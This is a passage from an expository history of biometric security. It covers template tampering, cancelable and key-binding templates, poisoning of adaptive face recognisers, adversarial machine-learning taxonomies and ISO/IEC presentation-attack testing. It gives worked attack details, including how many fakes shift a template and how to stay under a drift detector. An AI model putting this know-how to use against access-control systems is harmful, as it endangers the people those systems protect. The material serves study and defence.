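Deleting a stored template can lock its owner out or take a wanted person off a watchlist. It can also be the first step of another attack. If the system has no template for Marta, staff may fall back on checking her papers. Roberts warns that organisations seldom exercise such backup procedures, which makes them an easier target.

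Adler adds that an attacker can leave the template alone and change the identity attached to it, which a signature covering only the template will not reveal. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security firm ERNW demonstrated template tampering on Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's sign-in system for companies. Someone with administrator rights on a computer could get around the encryption on its face database and alter it so that the computer accepted one person's face as another's. An administrator already controls the files on the computer, so the attack's added benefit is access to the other person's company accounts. Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security protects against this kind of tampering by keeping templates and matching in memory that even an administrator cannot normally reach, but it requires hardware that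 many computers lack.

### Templates that can be cancelled

Even when the database is encrypted, ordinary matchers need the decrypted template, and if that template is stolen, the trait is compromised for good. ISO/IEC 24745, a standard first published in 2011, sets goals for a better design. Irreversibility means nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected record. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether two records come from the same person. Renewability means the system can cancel a record and issue a different one from the same trait. According to Joshi and colleagues, even several records from one trait must not together reveal the original.

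Cancelable biometrics, the IBM group's remedy for template theft, distorts the trait in a way that depends on a key. The system applies the same distortion at enrolment and at every verification, and an ordinary matcher compares the two distorted versions. On a grid of 400 cells, a simple key might move every minutia 137 cells onward, so that one in cell 57 ends up in cell 194. After a theft, the system chooses a new key and enrols Marta again, and the stolen template no longer matches. Different companies would use different keys, so their records would not match each other either.

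Real distortions have to be gentler than this, because a matcher must still match two slightly different samples from the same person after distortion. Adler describes a fingerprint version that moves and turns minutiae in a pattern modelled on the electric field around randomly placed charges. It increased false rejections by 5%. Faces are harder to distort, since ordinary face software will not detect a badly warped face.

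Adler objected that a thief with the key can undo the distortion. In the toy example, subtracting 137 from 194 gives 57 again. The key is unlikely to be better protected than a password or PIN, so Adler concluded that in many applications a cancelable template offers no security advantage over an ordinary encrypted one. This comparison leaves out one benefit, which is that the matcher handles only distorted versions, so an attacker who can read only its memory doesn't get the original.

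A designer could also choose a distortion that sends several cells to the same place, so that even the key does not determine where each minutia came from. This protects Marta's original template, but it does not protect the storeroom, because a thief who has both the key and the distorted template can work out a set of minutiae that distorts into the right pattern, and the system will accept it. Merging cells also makes different people's prints more alike, which tends to raise the FAR. No distortion stops a gelatin copy made from a print on a glass, because the system distorts the copy exactly as it distorts Marta's finger.

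### Locking a key with an iris

Biometric encryption stores a combination of the trait and a secret key, without storing either one openly. Adler describes an iris scheme by Hao and colleagues that uses exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The table shows a small example with a three-bit key and a fifteen-bit iris code, which repeats each key bit five times as its error-correcting code.

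| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key with each bit repeated | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| Iris code at enrolment | 01101 | 11010 | 00111 |
| Stored record (exclusive-or of the two rows above) | 10010 | 11010 | 11000 |
| Iris code at verification | 01111 | 11000 | 01110 |
| Exclusive-or of record and new code | 11101 | 00010 | 10110 |
| Majority in each block | 1 | 0 | 1 |

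The new iris code differs from the old one in four of the fifteen bits, but the majority vote still recovers the key. A stranger's iris code would match Marta's in only about half its bits, so each recovered bit would be little better than a guess. Hao and colleagues used 2,048-bit iris codes and a 140-bit key. They needed two error-correcting codes, one for scattered errors and one for the runs of errors that eyelashes and reflections cause. Their scheme failed to release the key to its owner 0.47% of the time.

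Renewal is easy, because the system can combine the same iris with a new key. Irreversibility holds only as long as the key stays secret. Anyone with the record and the key can repeat the key bits and apply exclusive-or again. In the first block, applying it to 10010 and 11111 gives 01101, Marta's iris code. Adler's objection to cancelable biometrics therefore applies here too.

The simple scheme also fails to provide unlinkability. Suppose a second company locks the key 011 with Marta's later iris code, which gives the record 01111 00111 10001. The exclusive-or of the two companies' records is 11101 11101 01001. The iris codes mostly cancel out, so one value predominates in each block. Fifteen bits are too few to distinguish this from chance, but with 2,048 bits and the same error-correcting code at both companies, someone comparing the records could tell that they belong to one person.

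The length of the key also has little bearing on how secure the scheme is. At a FAR of 0.1%, an attacker needs about a thousand samples, whether the key has 40 bits or 140. An attacker with a copy of the record can try them offline, where no system counts the attempts. Adler reports an analysis that found an equal error rate of about 6.3% for a fingerprint scheme that hides the real minutiae among random decoys. At that rate, an attacker would need an average of 16 other people's fingerprints to open the record. Some schemes came with mathematical security proofs, but Adler argues that these relied on unrealistic models of biometric data, whose parts are strongly correlated.

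## Poisoned templates and the link to adversarial machine learning (2006–2015)

In the diagrams so far, an attacker who wants to change Marta's template has to get into the database or tamper with the channel from it. But some biometric systems update their own templates. Faces age, and people grow beards or buy new glasses, so these adaptive systems work some of the samples they accept into the stored template. Anyone who can get such a sample accepted can change the template while standing in front of the camera. In 2012, four researchers at the University of Cagliari calculated how far an attacker can shift a template this way, using mathematics that others had developed for network monitors.

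### Three axes for attacks on learning systems

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, laid the groundwork in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Their example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and learns from examples to tell normal activity from hostile activity. They classified attacks on such a program along three axes.

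Influence describes whether the attacker can change what the system learns. In a causative attack, the attacker does this by controlling some of the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished system, for example by sending it test inputs. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get hostile input accepted as harmless, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that people can no longer use the system. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, where any success is enough.

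The three axes have two settings each, which gives eight classes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with a spam filter that classifies messages by their words. The table pairs those examples with invented equivalents for the storeroom.

| Influence and violation | Spam filter | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Send harmless messages built from the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to let it through | Shift Marta's template until the system takes the intruder for her |
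| Causative, availability | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail | Shift Marta's template until the system rejects her |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise a spam so that the finished filter passes it | Present a gelatin copy of Marta's finger |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood somebody's inbox | Smear the sensor so that it rejects rightful users |

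The attack in the top row works because a filter that only counts words scores "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" the same as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A spammer sends the harmless version first, waits for the filter to retrain, and then sends the sales pitch. The attack in any row can be targeted or indiscriminate. For example, an attacker making a gelatin finger might need to copy Marta's print specifically, or might copy the print of whichever colleague left the clearest one.

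Unlike the IBM points, these axes describe what the interference does. Barreno and colleagues say little about where an attack occurs, because their attacker acts only by supplying data. They are more explicit than the IBM group about what the attacker knows, assuming knowledge of the learning algorithm and often of something about the training set. They prefer to overestimate the attacker.

The definitions do not involve biometric recognition. Besides intrusion detection and spam, Barreno and colleagues mentioned web services, online agents, virus detection and cluster monitoring in 2006, and the 2010 paper gives similar examples. They present their analysis as the ordinary computer-security practice of stating a system's goals and then profiling its attackers. These examples can't rule out an unacknowledged debt to the biometric literature, but the axes can be explained without one. Integrity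 and availability were standard terms in computer security, and the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks has no counterpart among the eight numbered points.

Barreno and colleagues' 2006 paper still includes a warning that applies directly to adaptive biometrics: an adversary can influence how a system changes if it keeps training while in use, and such gradual attacks may be hard to detect. They also analysed an attack on a very simple learner and derived a lower bound on the effort it requires. Two of them, Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph, published further bounds the same year. In 2010 Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov extended the analysis to online anomaly detection, where a program keeps updating its model of normal traffic.

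### Moving a template

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), applied those results to a face recogniser. It describes each image by its eigenface features and stores one template per person, the average $x_c$ of $n$ enrolment images. A new sample $x$ scores

$$s(x, x_c) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - x_c \rVert}$$

so an exact match scores 1. If a score reaches not only the decision threshold but also a stricter update threshold $\theta_c$, the system moves the template towards the sample:

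$$x_c' = x_c + \frac{x - x_c}{n}$$

With five enrolment images, each update moves the template a fifth of the way toward the new sample. Since the score depends only on distance, the update threshold is equivalent to a maximum distance $d_c = 1/\theta_c - 1$, and the system updates the template only with samples within that distance of it.

The attacker wants to drag the template to their own face, $x_a$. A fake beyond $d_c$ changes nothing, and one very close to the template hardly moves it. The best fake lies exactly at distance $d_c$, in the direction of the attacker's face:

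$$x = x_c + d_c\,u, \qquad u = \frac{x_a - x_c}{\lVert x_a - x_c \rVert}$$

Each such fake moves the template by $d_c/n$. If the template starts at distance $D$ from the attacker's face, it comes within $d_c$ of that face after $n(D - d_c)/d_c$ updates.

If $D$ is 10, $d_c$ is 2 and $n$ is 5, each fake moves the template by 0.4. The attacker then needs 20 fakes to cover the 8 units between their face and the edge of the update region.

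| Fakes accepted | Distance from Marta's original template | Distance from the attacker's face | Attacker's share in the next fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 15 | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 100% |

The last column describes each fake as a blend of the two faces, which is accurate in this feature space. The attacker begins with a printed picture that is mostly Marta, prints a slightly different one each time, and ends by showing their own face. From then on they need no picture, and a guard watching the camera sees a person looking into it normally. Without this advantage over holding up a photograph, there would be little point in poisoning, because an attacker whose fakes pass the update threshold can already get in as Marta with a fake. A liveness check that stops the first print also stops the poisoning.

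Marta's own visits can pull the template back, which works against the attacker. Suppose her samples always fall exactly on her original template. When the template is 2 away from her, a visit pulls it back by 0.4, which is what one fake gains. If she visits as often as the attacker, the template never gets further from her than 2. If the attacker manages two fakes for each of her visits, the eighth fake pushes the template past 2. Her samples then lie outside the update region, so her visits no longer pull the template back.

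All this assumes that $n$ stays at 5, which Biggio and colleagues call the finite-window policy. Under the infinite-window policy, the system averages every sample it has ever learned from, so $n$ grows by one with each update and each fake moves the template less than the one before. The same attack then takes 296 fakes instead of 20. For an attacker whose face lies 20 away instead of 10, the finite window requires 45 fakes and the infinite window about 44,600. (The paper's printed bounds use the update threshold where the geometry calls for $d_c$, apparently by mistake.) But under the infinite window, the template hardly adapts to changes in its owner's face after a few years of use. Biggio and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade ease of adaptation against security.

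### Results on forty faces

They simulated the attack on 2,400 webcam pictures of 40 people, 60 of each person, taken in two sessions about two weeks apart. For each person, they used ten pictures for the template, ten to set the thresholds and forty for testing. They set the decision threshold for a FAR of 1% and the update threshold at the level where no impostor passed.

Each person played the attacker against every other person, which gave 1,560 pairs. Under the finite-window policy, 10 to 20 fakes were usually enough to replace the victim's template completely with the attacker's. Biggio and colleagues thought that an attacker often couldn't make more than ten attempts without being caught, so they also measured the effect of fewer fakes. After five, the system accepted the attacker's own face in 10% to 20% of attempts, up from about 1%, and still accepted the victim about as often as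 before. After ten, it accepted the attacker nearly half the time for most victims, and accepted the victim much less often than the attacker.

The attacker gains access well before the template has finished moving, because pictures of one person vary around their average and some of the attacker's are soon close enough to the template to be accepted. The timing also matters for detection, since the victim has no reason to complain during the first five fakes.

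The attack took far longer with the infinite window, though acceptance of the attacker still rose noticeably within the first few fakes. Reducing the number of enrolment pictures from ten to five halved the number of fakes needed, as the formula predicts.

The recogniser was weak even without an attack, rejecting several users more than half the time because lighting and expression varied a great deal between sessions. For most users the update threshold was so strict that none of their genuine pictures triggered an update. The update mechanism in this test therefore helped the attacker but did almost nothing for genuine users. The simulation left out genuine visits during the attack, but with such strict thresholds these visits would rarely have pulled the template back.

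The attacker in these tests knew the features, the thresholds, the update rule and the victim's template. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, describe a follow-up in which the attacker doesn't have the template and starts from a similar photograph, perhaps from a social network. The photograph only has to be close enough to trigger the first update. Their example takes 14 fakes, while Russu shows a fully informed attacker using nine. Both used five enrolment pictures. Roli and colleagues regard the victim's loss of access as a side effect. Storing several templates per person can reduce it, which would help an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

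### Watching the direction of change

Russu describes a defence the group called template sanitization. The system keeps the last $k$ versions of each template. After an update, it measures how far the template has moved over those $k$ updates, and if the distance exceeds a limit $d_s$, it restores the old version, alerts an administrator, or both. The idea is that genuine samples scatter in many directions, so their effects partly cancel, whereas the fakes all push the template in the same direction.

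With $k = 16$ and steps of 0.4, sixteen fakes pushing in the same direction move the template by 6.4. Sixteen genuine updates of the same size in random directions typically move it by about $0.4 \times \sqrt{16} = 1.6$, so a limit of 2 would separate the two fairly well. In Russu's example, with one attacker and one victim, the system detected the poisoning after four updates and restored an earlier template, and the acceptance rates for both people stayed normal.

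An attacker who knows about the check can use fakes that lie closer to the current template. Russu concedes this but argues that the attack then takes significantly more attempts. How many more depends on the settings. With a limit of 2 over 16 updates, the attacker can move the template by only 0.125 at a time and needs 64 fakes instead of 20. With a limit of 1.5 over four updates, the attacker can move it by 0.375 at a time and needs 22 fakes, two more than without the check.

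A tighter limit would catch more patient attackers, but genuine change can also have a direction. A man who grows a beard over two months moves his template steadily the same way, and adaptation is meant to follow such changes. Barreno and colleagues proposed testing a retrained system on a set of known intrusions. A biometric version of this check would compare each updated template with everyone else's enrolment pictures. If the attacker is a colleague, their score against Marta's template would climb with every fake, however small the steps. The check would miss an outsider whose face is not on file.

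Giulio Lovisotto, Simon Eberz and Ivan Martinovic revisited the attack in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), using recognisers based on deep neural networks instead of eigenfaces. Their attacker can't inject data after the camera and knows neither the victim's template nor the decision boundary. The attacker prepares intermediate samples between the attacker's face and the victim's, and tries to keep rejections to a minimum because they attract attention. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew which network the system used, and in around 15% when the attacker had to develop the samples on substitute networks.

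Their detector also relies on the consistent direction of poisoned updates. They tested it against genuine changes in appearance that might also have a consistent direction, and it had an equal error rate of 7% to 14%. At that setting, it would wrongly flag roughly one genuine update in ten, which is tolerable if the system just skips flagged updates but a nuisance if somebody has to investigate each one. It caught over 99% of attacks after two poisoned samples.

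### Eleven points and three scenarios

The Cagliari group began to study the poisoning of face templates before anyone had reported a criminal doing it, and they thought this was the right time. Roli and colleagues contrast their approach with the history of image spam. In 2006 and 2007 spammers evaded text-only filters by putting their text in pictures. Companies responded with software that reads words in pictures, and spammers then distorted the pictures. The group wanted designers to model the attacker, simulate the attack and measure its effect before deploying a system.

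Their framework starts from the Berkeley axes and describes the attacker's knowledge and capabilities in more detail. Its freely available version, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers* (2017), lists biometric authentication with network intrusion detection and spam filtering as typical security uses of pattern classification. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015) used the framework in *Adversarial biometric recognition* to review the field of biometric security. Russu, one of that paper's five authors, presents the same work in his thesis.

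The review keeps the eight IBM points under their original numbers and adds the fusion rule that combines several scores (point 9), the update threshold (point 10) and the update policy (point 11). The group then sorts all eleven by location, as earlier biometric surveys had done.

| Location | Points | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | Fake traits |
| Interfaces and channels | 2, 4, 7 | Replay; hill climbing at points 2 and 4 |
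| Modules and algorithms | 3, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 | Malicious software |
| Template database | 6 | Theft, substitution and deletion of templates |

The new points fit the model awkwardly. Russu says that all three concern adaptive systems, but any system with several templates or traits has a fusion rule, even if it does not adapt. The table lists malicious software as the attack on points 10 and 11, yet template poisoning requires none. The attacker presents pictures at point 1, the update threshold and policy work as designed, and the template at point 6 changes. Points 10 and 11 therefore mark rules that an attacker exploits, whereas most of the older points mark places where an attacker interferes. Russu also omits the enrolment points that the IBM group added in 2002 and the data used to train the feature extractor.

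The other half of the review groups attacks by purpose, into three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the attacker violates | Stage | Work that the group places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Verification | Matsumoto's gelatin fingers |
| Poisoning | Integrity, availability or both | Enrolment or update | The group's own attacks on face templates |
| Privacy | Privacy | Verification | Adler's hill climbing |

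Barreno and colleagues did not include privacy among the violations they listed in 2010. A later extension of their taxonomy added it, and it clearly applies to biometrics. The review treats hill climbing as a preliminary step that gives an attacker who has no photograph or lifted print of the victim something to use in evasion or poisoning.

Attacks at the same numbered point can fall under different scenarios. A printed face at point 1 is evasion if the template stays fixed, but may be poisoning if the system learns from what it accepts. Poisoning can also happen at different points, since an administrator can swap Marta's template by hand and a stranger can shift it with twenty photographs. The numbered points still matter for defence, because better access control stops the administrator and a liveness check stops the stranger.

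Stating what the attacker knows also clarifies older experiments. The review classifies Matsumoto's impressions from willing owners as perfect knowledge of the trait, and a print lifted from a surface as limited knowledge because the attacker sees only part of the finger.

The machine-learning view led to at least one sound warning. Adler and Uludag had seen returning only a yes-or-no decision as a defence against hill climbing. Russu points out that researchers in adversarial learning had already reverse-engineered classifiers from their decisions alone, so an attacker might do the same to a biometric system. Rahimi and colleagues confirmed this by recovering face templates from yes-or-no answers. Russu also mentions adding randomness to the system's output, one of the countermeasures that nobody had yet tried on biometrics. This would mean sometimes giving the wrong answer to people near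 the threshold, many of whom are rightful users whose samples happened to match poorly.

The word "evasion" caused some confusion when it moved between fields. The Cagliari group's use of it includes impersonation. Evans, Marcel and colleagues, in *Guest Editorial*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the review, use it for altering a trait to avoid recognition, and call impersonation "spoofing". In both uses, the attacker wants the system to put them in the harmless class, which is "this is Marta" at the storeroom door and "nobody we know" on a watchlist.

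### Better fakes and combined traits

One example in the review shows what an attacker gains from knowing the matcher. Suppose that the system averages the scores against $n$ templates, as in the fusion rule from the first section, and that the attacker has collected $n$ other photographs of the victim, $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$. The attacker can't compute the real score but can estimate it by putting the photographs in place of the templates, and then look for the face that maximises the estimate:

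$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(x, \hat{x}_j)$$

The search takes small steps in the direction that raises the estimate, then converts the resulting features back into a picture to print. It resembles hill climbing but sends nothing to the system, so a limit on attempts or a hidden score would not hinder it. In the published example, three photographs of the victim scored 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56, and the computed face scored 0.63. At a threshold of 0.60, only the computed face would have passed. The example covers one victim and a simple recogniser, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. The method also requires the attacker to know the feature extractor, the matcher and the fusion rule.

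The fusion rule matters even more when a system combines different traits, as the IBM group had recommended. Russu warns that a single fake trait can fool such a system unless the designer chooses the rule carefully.

Suppose the storeroom door opens when the average of a fingerprint score and a face score is at least 0.60. An intruder presents a good gelatin copy of Marta's finger, which scores 0.95, and his own face, which scores 0.30. The average is 0.625, so the door opens. Under a stricter rule, each trait must pass separately. If each trait has a FAR of 1%, the combined FAR is the 0.01% calculated earlier. But an intruder whose fake finger always passes only has to pass the face check, so his chance of getting in is 1%, a hundred times the combined FAR.

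A designer might instead weigh each score by how much more often it occurs among genuine users than among strangers. If a fingerprint score of 0.95 is 5,000 times as common among genuine users, and a face score of 0.30 is 100 times as common among strangers, the combined ratio is 50 to 1 in favour of the claim. A system that accepts anything above 10 to 1 then lets the intruder in. The designer estimated the 5,000 from zero-effort impostors, who almost never produce such a fingerprint score. If the designer assumes instead that one impostor in a hundred carries a good copy of the fingerprint, the 5,000 drops to about 98 and the combined ratio to roughly even. The system now rejects the intruder, but it also rejects Marta whenever bad lighting gives her a face score of 0.30, however well her finger matches.

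The result depends on how good the designer expects the copies to be. Biggio had studied this with Zahid Akhtar and others in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012), which used actual fakes of faces and fingerprints. They confirmed that a fake of one trait can defeat a system that checks two. They also found that the usual worst-case assumption, that fakes score as well as the real trait, can be too pessimistic, so a system designed around it may reject more honest users than necessary.

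### Which field borrowed from which

Biggio and colleagues in the Cagliari group cite the 2006 Berkeley paper when they introduce biometrics as a case of machine learning under attack, and they say that their bounds come from work on anomaly detection. Biggio also worked with Nelson, a co-author of the Berkeley paper. Their 2012 paper with Laskov, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, is about attacks on a standard type of classifier. They note there that earlier researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, so the idea reached biometrics while it was still new in machine learning.

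Russu explains that the group brought the framework to biometrics because, he writes, all existing work on biometric security had disregarded the specific weaknesses that pattern recognition algorithms introduce. This is fair to the numbered lists, where the matcher is usually something that a Trojan horse replaces, but too sweeping for the field as a whole. The universal wolf that Une and colleagues found and Adler's enrolment attack on a shared threshold, both published in 2007, already exploited such weaknesses. Earlier work lacked a general method for finding them and calculating the best attack.

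The attack points were also used in a machine-learning threat model, although only in its biometric version. Roli and colleagues state that their general framework covers attacks that manipulate data and excludes attacks on physical equipment such as sensors. Their review of biometric security could hardly exclude physical attacks, so it described the attacker's capability partly by location, using the IBM numbers.

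In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli of the Cagliari group date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a message could fool simple spam filters. They add that Matsumoto and colleagues had misled biometric systems with fake fingerprints even earlier. Biggio and Roli, who worked in both fields, thus treat the gelatin fingers as a precedent, but this does not show that the researchers who attacked spam filters in 2004 had heard of them.

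## Standards for fake traits and injected images (2016–2026)

In 2002 the field had no agreed way to measure how often a liveness check fails. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC supplied one in their joint ISO/IEC 30107 series. Part 1, on terms and framework, came out in 2016, and Part 3, on testing, in 2017. Second editions replaced both in 2023.

### What counts as a presentation attack

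ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device with the goal of interfering with the biometric system. The trait or object that the attacker presents is the presentation attack instrument, such as a gelatin finger, a photograph, a dead person's finger, or a living finger with altered ridges. A presentation without such a goal is bona fide. Presentation attack detection (PAD) automatically sorts presentations into these two classes.

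PAD is broader than the older idea of a liveness check, so ISO/IEC treats liveness detection as one kind of PAD. The woman who had surgeons alter her fingerprints, for example, put living fingers on the border scanner, and a perfect liveness check would have let her through. The definitions also separate impostors, who want to be recognised as someone else, from concealers, who want to avoid recognition. Both need an instrument that passes the PAD and the quality check, but an impostor's must also match a stored template, while a concealer's must match none.

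The definition of a presentation attack depends on the person's goal, which no sensor can measure. Someone with a plaster on her fingertip and a smuggler with glue on his may produce much the same image on a fingerprint scanner. ISO/IEC acknowledges in its notes that presentation attack detection (PAD) cannot infer intent, and that a system may be unable to tell an attack from a clumsy presentation.

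The most useful term for testing is "species". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) defines a species as a class of instruments that share a production method but copy different people's traits. Gelatin copies of ten people's fingers, all made by the same recipe, are one species. Several copies of one person's finger made by that recipe are a series. Small changes in a recipe can affect the result, so ISO/IEC estimates that a tester could easily define tens of thousands of fingerprint species from materials already in use.

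Part 3 also classifies attacks that involve no artefact. One is coercion, which Bolle and colleagues placed at the sensor in 2002 and which ISO/IEC considers the hardest kind to detect automatically. Another is the zero-effort impostor attempt, which only the matcher can reject.

### What the framework shares with the IBM list

Part 1 contains a diagram of a biometric system with numbered arrows at its points of attack, much like the one the IBM researchers drew in 2001. The series covers only arrow 1, where someone presents a trait or an instrument to a properly working sensor. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) shows a nine-point diagram of this kind. Its first five points follow the IBM order, from the sensor to the matcher. It also marks a point for changing the score, which the IBM list did not have.

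The diagram closely resembles the IBM group's, but its origin is uncertain because neither the caption in Part 1 nor the clause around it credits the group. The clause refers readers to another document for attacks at other points.

The influence of the experimental work is easier to document. The bibliography of Part 3 includes Matsumoto's paper on gelatin fingers, the *c't* magazine test, Une and colleagues' paper on wolf attacks and Adler's reconstruction of faces from match scores. ISO/IEC also uses the animal names, calling an artefact meant to match many people a "wolf artefact". The bibliography does not include the IBM papers, so the only evidence that Part 3 drew on the numbered list of attack points is the similarity between them.

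### Two error rates and the worst species

A PAD can make two kinds of mistake. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one species that the PAD passes as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks. The Czech edition of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2024), records each result as $r_i = 1$ if the PAD classifies presentation $i$ as an attack and $r_i = 0$ if it does not. With $N_s$ attacks of species $s$ and $N_b$ genuine presentations, the rates are

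$$\text{APCER}_s = 1 - \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s} r_i, \qquad \text{BPCER} = \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b} r_i$$

Suppose a laboratory tests the storeroom's fingerprint reader with three species and makes 300 attempts with each.

| Species | Attempts | Passed as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper print | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Silicone copy | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Gelatin copy | 300 | 45 | 15% |
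| All attempts pooled | 900 | 57 | 6.3% |

The pooled figure of 6.3% hides the weakness, because an attacker who learns that gelatin works will not bother with paper. ISO/IEC requires testers to report every species separately. To summarise them, it recommends the rate of the most successful species within a given attack potential:

$$\text{APCER}_{AP} = \max_{s \,\in\, A_{AP}} \text{APCER}_s$$

Here $A_{AP}$ is the set of species that an attacker with that attack potential could use. Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack takes, similar to the score Henniger and colleagues gave each step of their attack tree. If all three copies are easy to make, the reader's rate is 15%. If good gelatin copies took rare skill, the rate would be 3% against ordinary attackers and 15% against skilled ones.

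The average is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the three species at random. ISO/IEC notes that attackers who know less than the laboratory will have a lower success rate than the maximum. The maximum is still the safer basis for a security decision because testers can't count on the attacker's ignorance.

ISO/IEC gives an example in which the average would favour the wrong product. One system detects every attack with nine of ten species and none with the tenth, or 90% overall. The other detects 85% of attacks with each species. In a security analysis the first system is worse, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets in every time. It is the better choice only if something else keeps attackers from using that species.

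The BPCER matters because any PAD system can reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everybody. Testers therefore have to report both rates, and ISO/IEC does not allow them to average the two. A biometric reader with an APCER of 15% and a BPCER of 1% would have the same average as one with the figures reversed, although the first lets in many more fakes and the second turns away many more genuine users. Testers may report a single figure if it fixes one of the rates. BPCER20, for example, is the BPCER at the setting where the APCER is 5%, or one in 20.

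Measuring the BPCER also takes a large sample. ISO/IEC recommends more genuine presentations than the "Rule of 30" requires. This rule of thumb calls for at least 30 observed errors, which takes about 3,000 presentations at a BPCER of 1%.

### A fake that passes still has to match

The APCER measures only the PAD. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks using a given species in which the whole system accepts the attacker as the victim. If the matcher accepted 36 of the 45 gelatin fingers that passed the reader's PAD, the IAPAR for gelatin would be 12%, compared with an APCER of 15%.

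The IAPAR depends on the decision threshold, so a vendor can lower it without improving the PAD. Part 3 gives the example of a system that accepts no fakes at one threshold but rejects 65% of genuine users. At a more usable threshold, it rejects only 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of fakes. To reveal this trade-off, the second edition added the sum of the IAPAR and the FRR, which is 65% at the first threshold and 42% at the second. The sum treats accepting an intruder and rejecting a genuine user as equally bad, the same fault ISO/IEC objects to in averaging the APCER and BPCER. Testers must also report the IAPAR and FRR separately, which limits the harm.

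### What a clean result proves

Suppose the laboratory improves the reader, makes 150 attempts with gelatin fingers and sees no acceptances. The measured APCER is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 150 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{150}$. A reader that passes one gelatin finger in a hundred would produce this result 22% of the time. The largest rate that the test leaves reasonably open, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

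$$(1-p)^{150} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 2\%$$

An attacker with three tries against a reader that accepts 2% of gelatin fingers would get in about 6% of the time. That is around 20 times the chance of a zero-effort impostor with three tries at a FAR of 0.1%.

Even the 2% limit assumes that the 150 attempts are independent. Laboratories often repeat attempts with the same finger, and some people's ridges copy better than others'. If the attempts came from 15 people's fingers, ten from each, and success depended entirely on whose finger it was, the test would amount to 15 independent trials and the limit would be about 18%.

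The result also holds only for that recipe as used by those testers. According to ISO/IEC, a different tester may get a higher or lower rate with the same species, and more practice with a material can raise the rate. A buyer cannot use the measured rate to judge instruments that the laboratory did not try.

A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. One gelatin finger that works repeatedly proves that the reader is vulnerable, and ISO/IEC notes that showing this takes few presentations. A strict laboratory can test in two rounds, first trying many instruments briefly and then concentrating on any that got through. It counts the attack as successful if one of those instruments works even once more.

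### Known instruments and unknown ones

Critics can fairly object, with support from Part 3, that such a test certifies a defence only against instruments the laboratory already knew. The annex to Part 3 sets a minimum of three species for fingerprint readers: silicone, a laser print, and gelatin with glycerine. Matsumoto had used silicone and gelatin in 2002. ISO/IEC adds that even hundreds of thousands of presentations would not yield error rates that apply to new materials, and that a slight change to hardware or software can make old measurements useless. A certificate may therefore no longer apply once the product is updated.

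Adding a species to a test can raise the highest APCER but never lower it, so a vendor that pays for its own test has a reason to prefer a short and familiar list of species.

The highest rate among the tested species is a better guide to untested attacks than the average, as ISO/IEC argues, but it is only a lower bound on the rate for the best possible attack. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, deals with untested attacks more convincingly. Its evaluators first run a functional test against standard fakes, then try to beat the PAD by any method within an agreed attack potential. If one of them builds a "golden fake" that works repeatedly, the product fails, however well it did in the functional test. This also can't prove that no better fake exists, but it requires evaluators to look for one rather than just work through a list.

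Part 3 sets no pass mark, so somebody else has to decide what APCER is acceptable. Its conformance rules apply to the evaluation, so a vendor who advertises a product as "compliant with ISO/IEC 30107-3" can truthfully mean only that a laboratory followed the prescribed method, whether the APCER was 0% or 50%.

### Where official rules set the limit

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63, cover how US federal agencies should check who is logging in. The 2017 version recommended that a biometric system stop at least 90% of presentation attacks of each relevant species. The fingerprint reader in the example above would miss that target if its matcher accepted every fake that passed the PAD, since 15% of the gelatin fingers would get through, although its pooled rate of 6.3% would meet it. The 2025 revision expresses the test in terms of the IAPAR and refers testers to Part 3 for the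 method. It still allows a biometric only with a physical device, such as a registered phone, so a thief with a copy of Marta's finger would need her phone too.

The FIDO Alliance's certification also limits the accept rate for each species separately. FIDO's evaluators assume that the attacker has the device and knows how it works, which suits a stolen phone that a thief can study. They sort attack instruments into three levels by the time, skill and equipment required and by how hard the victim's trait is to obtain. ISO/IEC cites this scheme as an example of rating attacks by effort.

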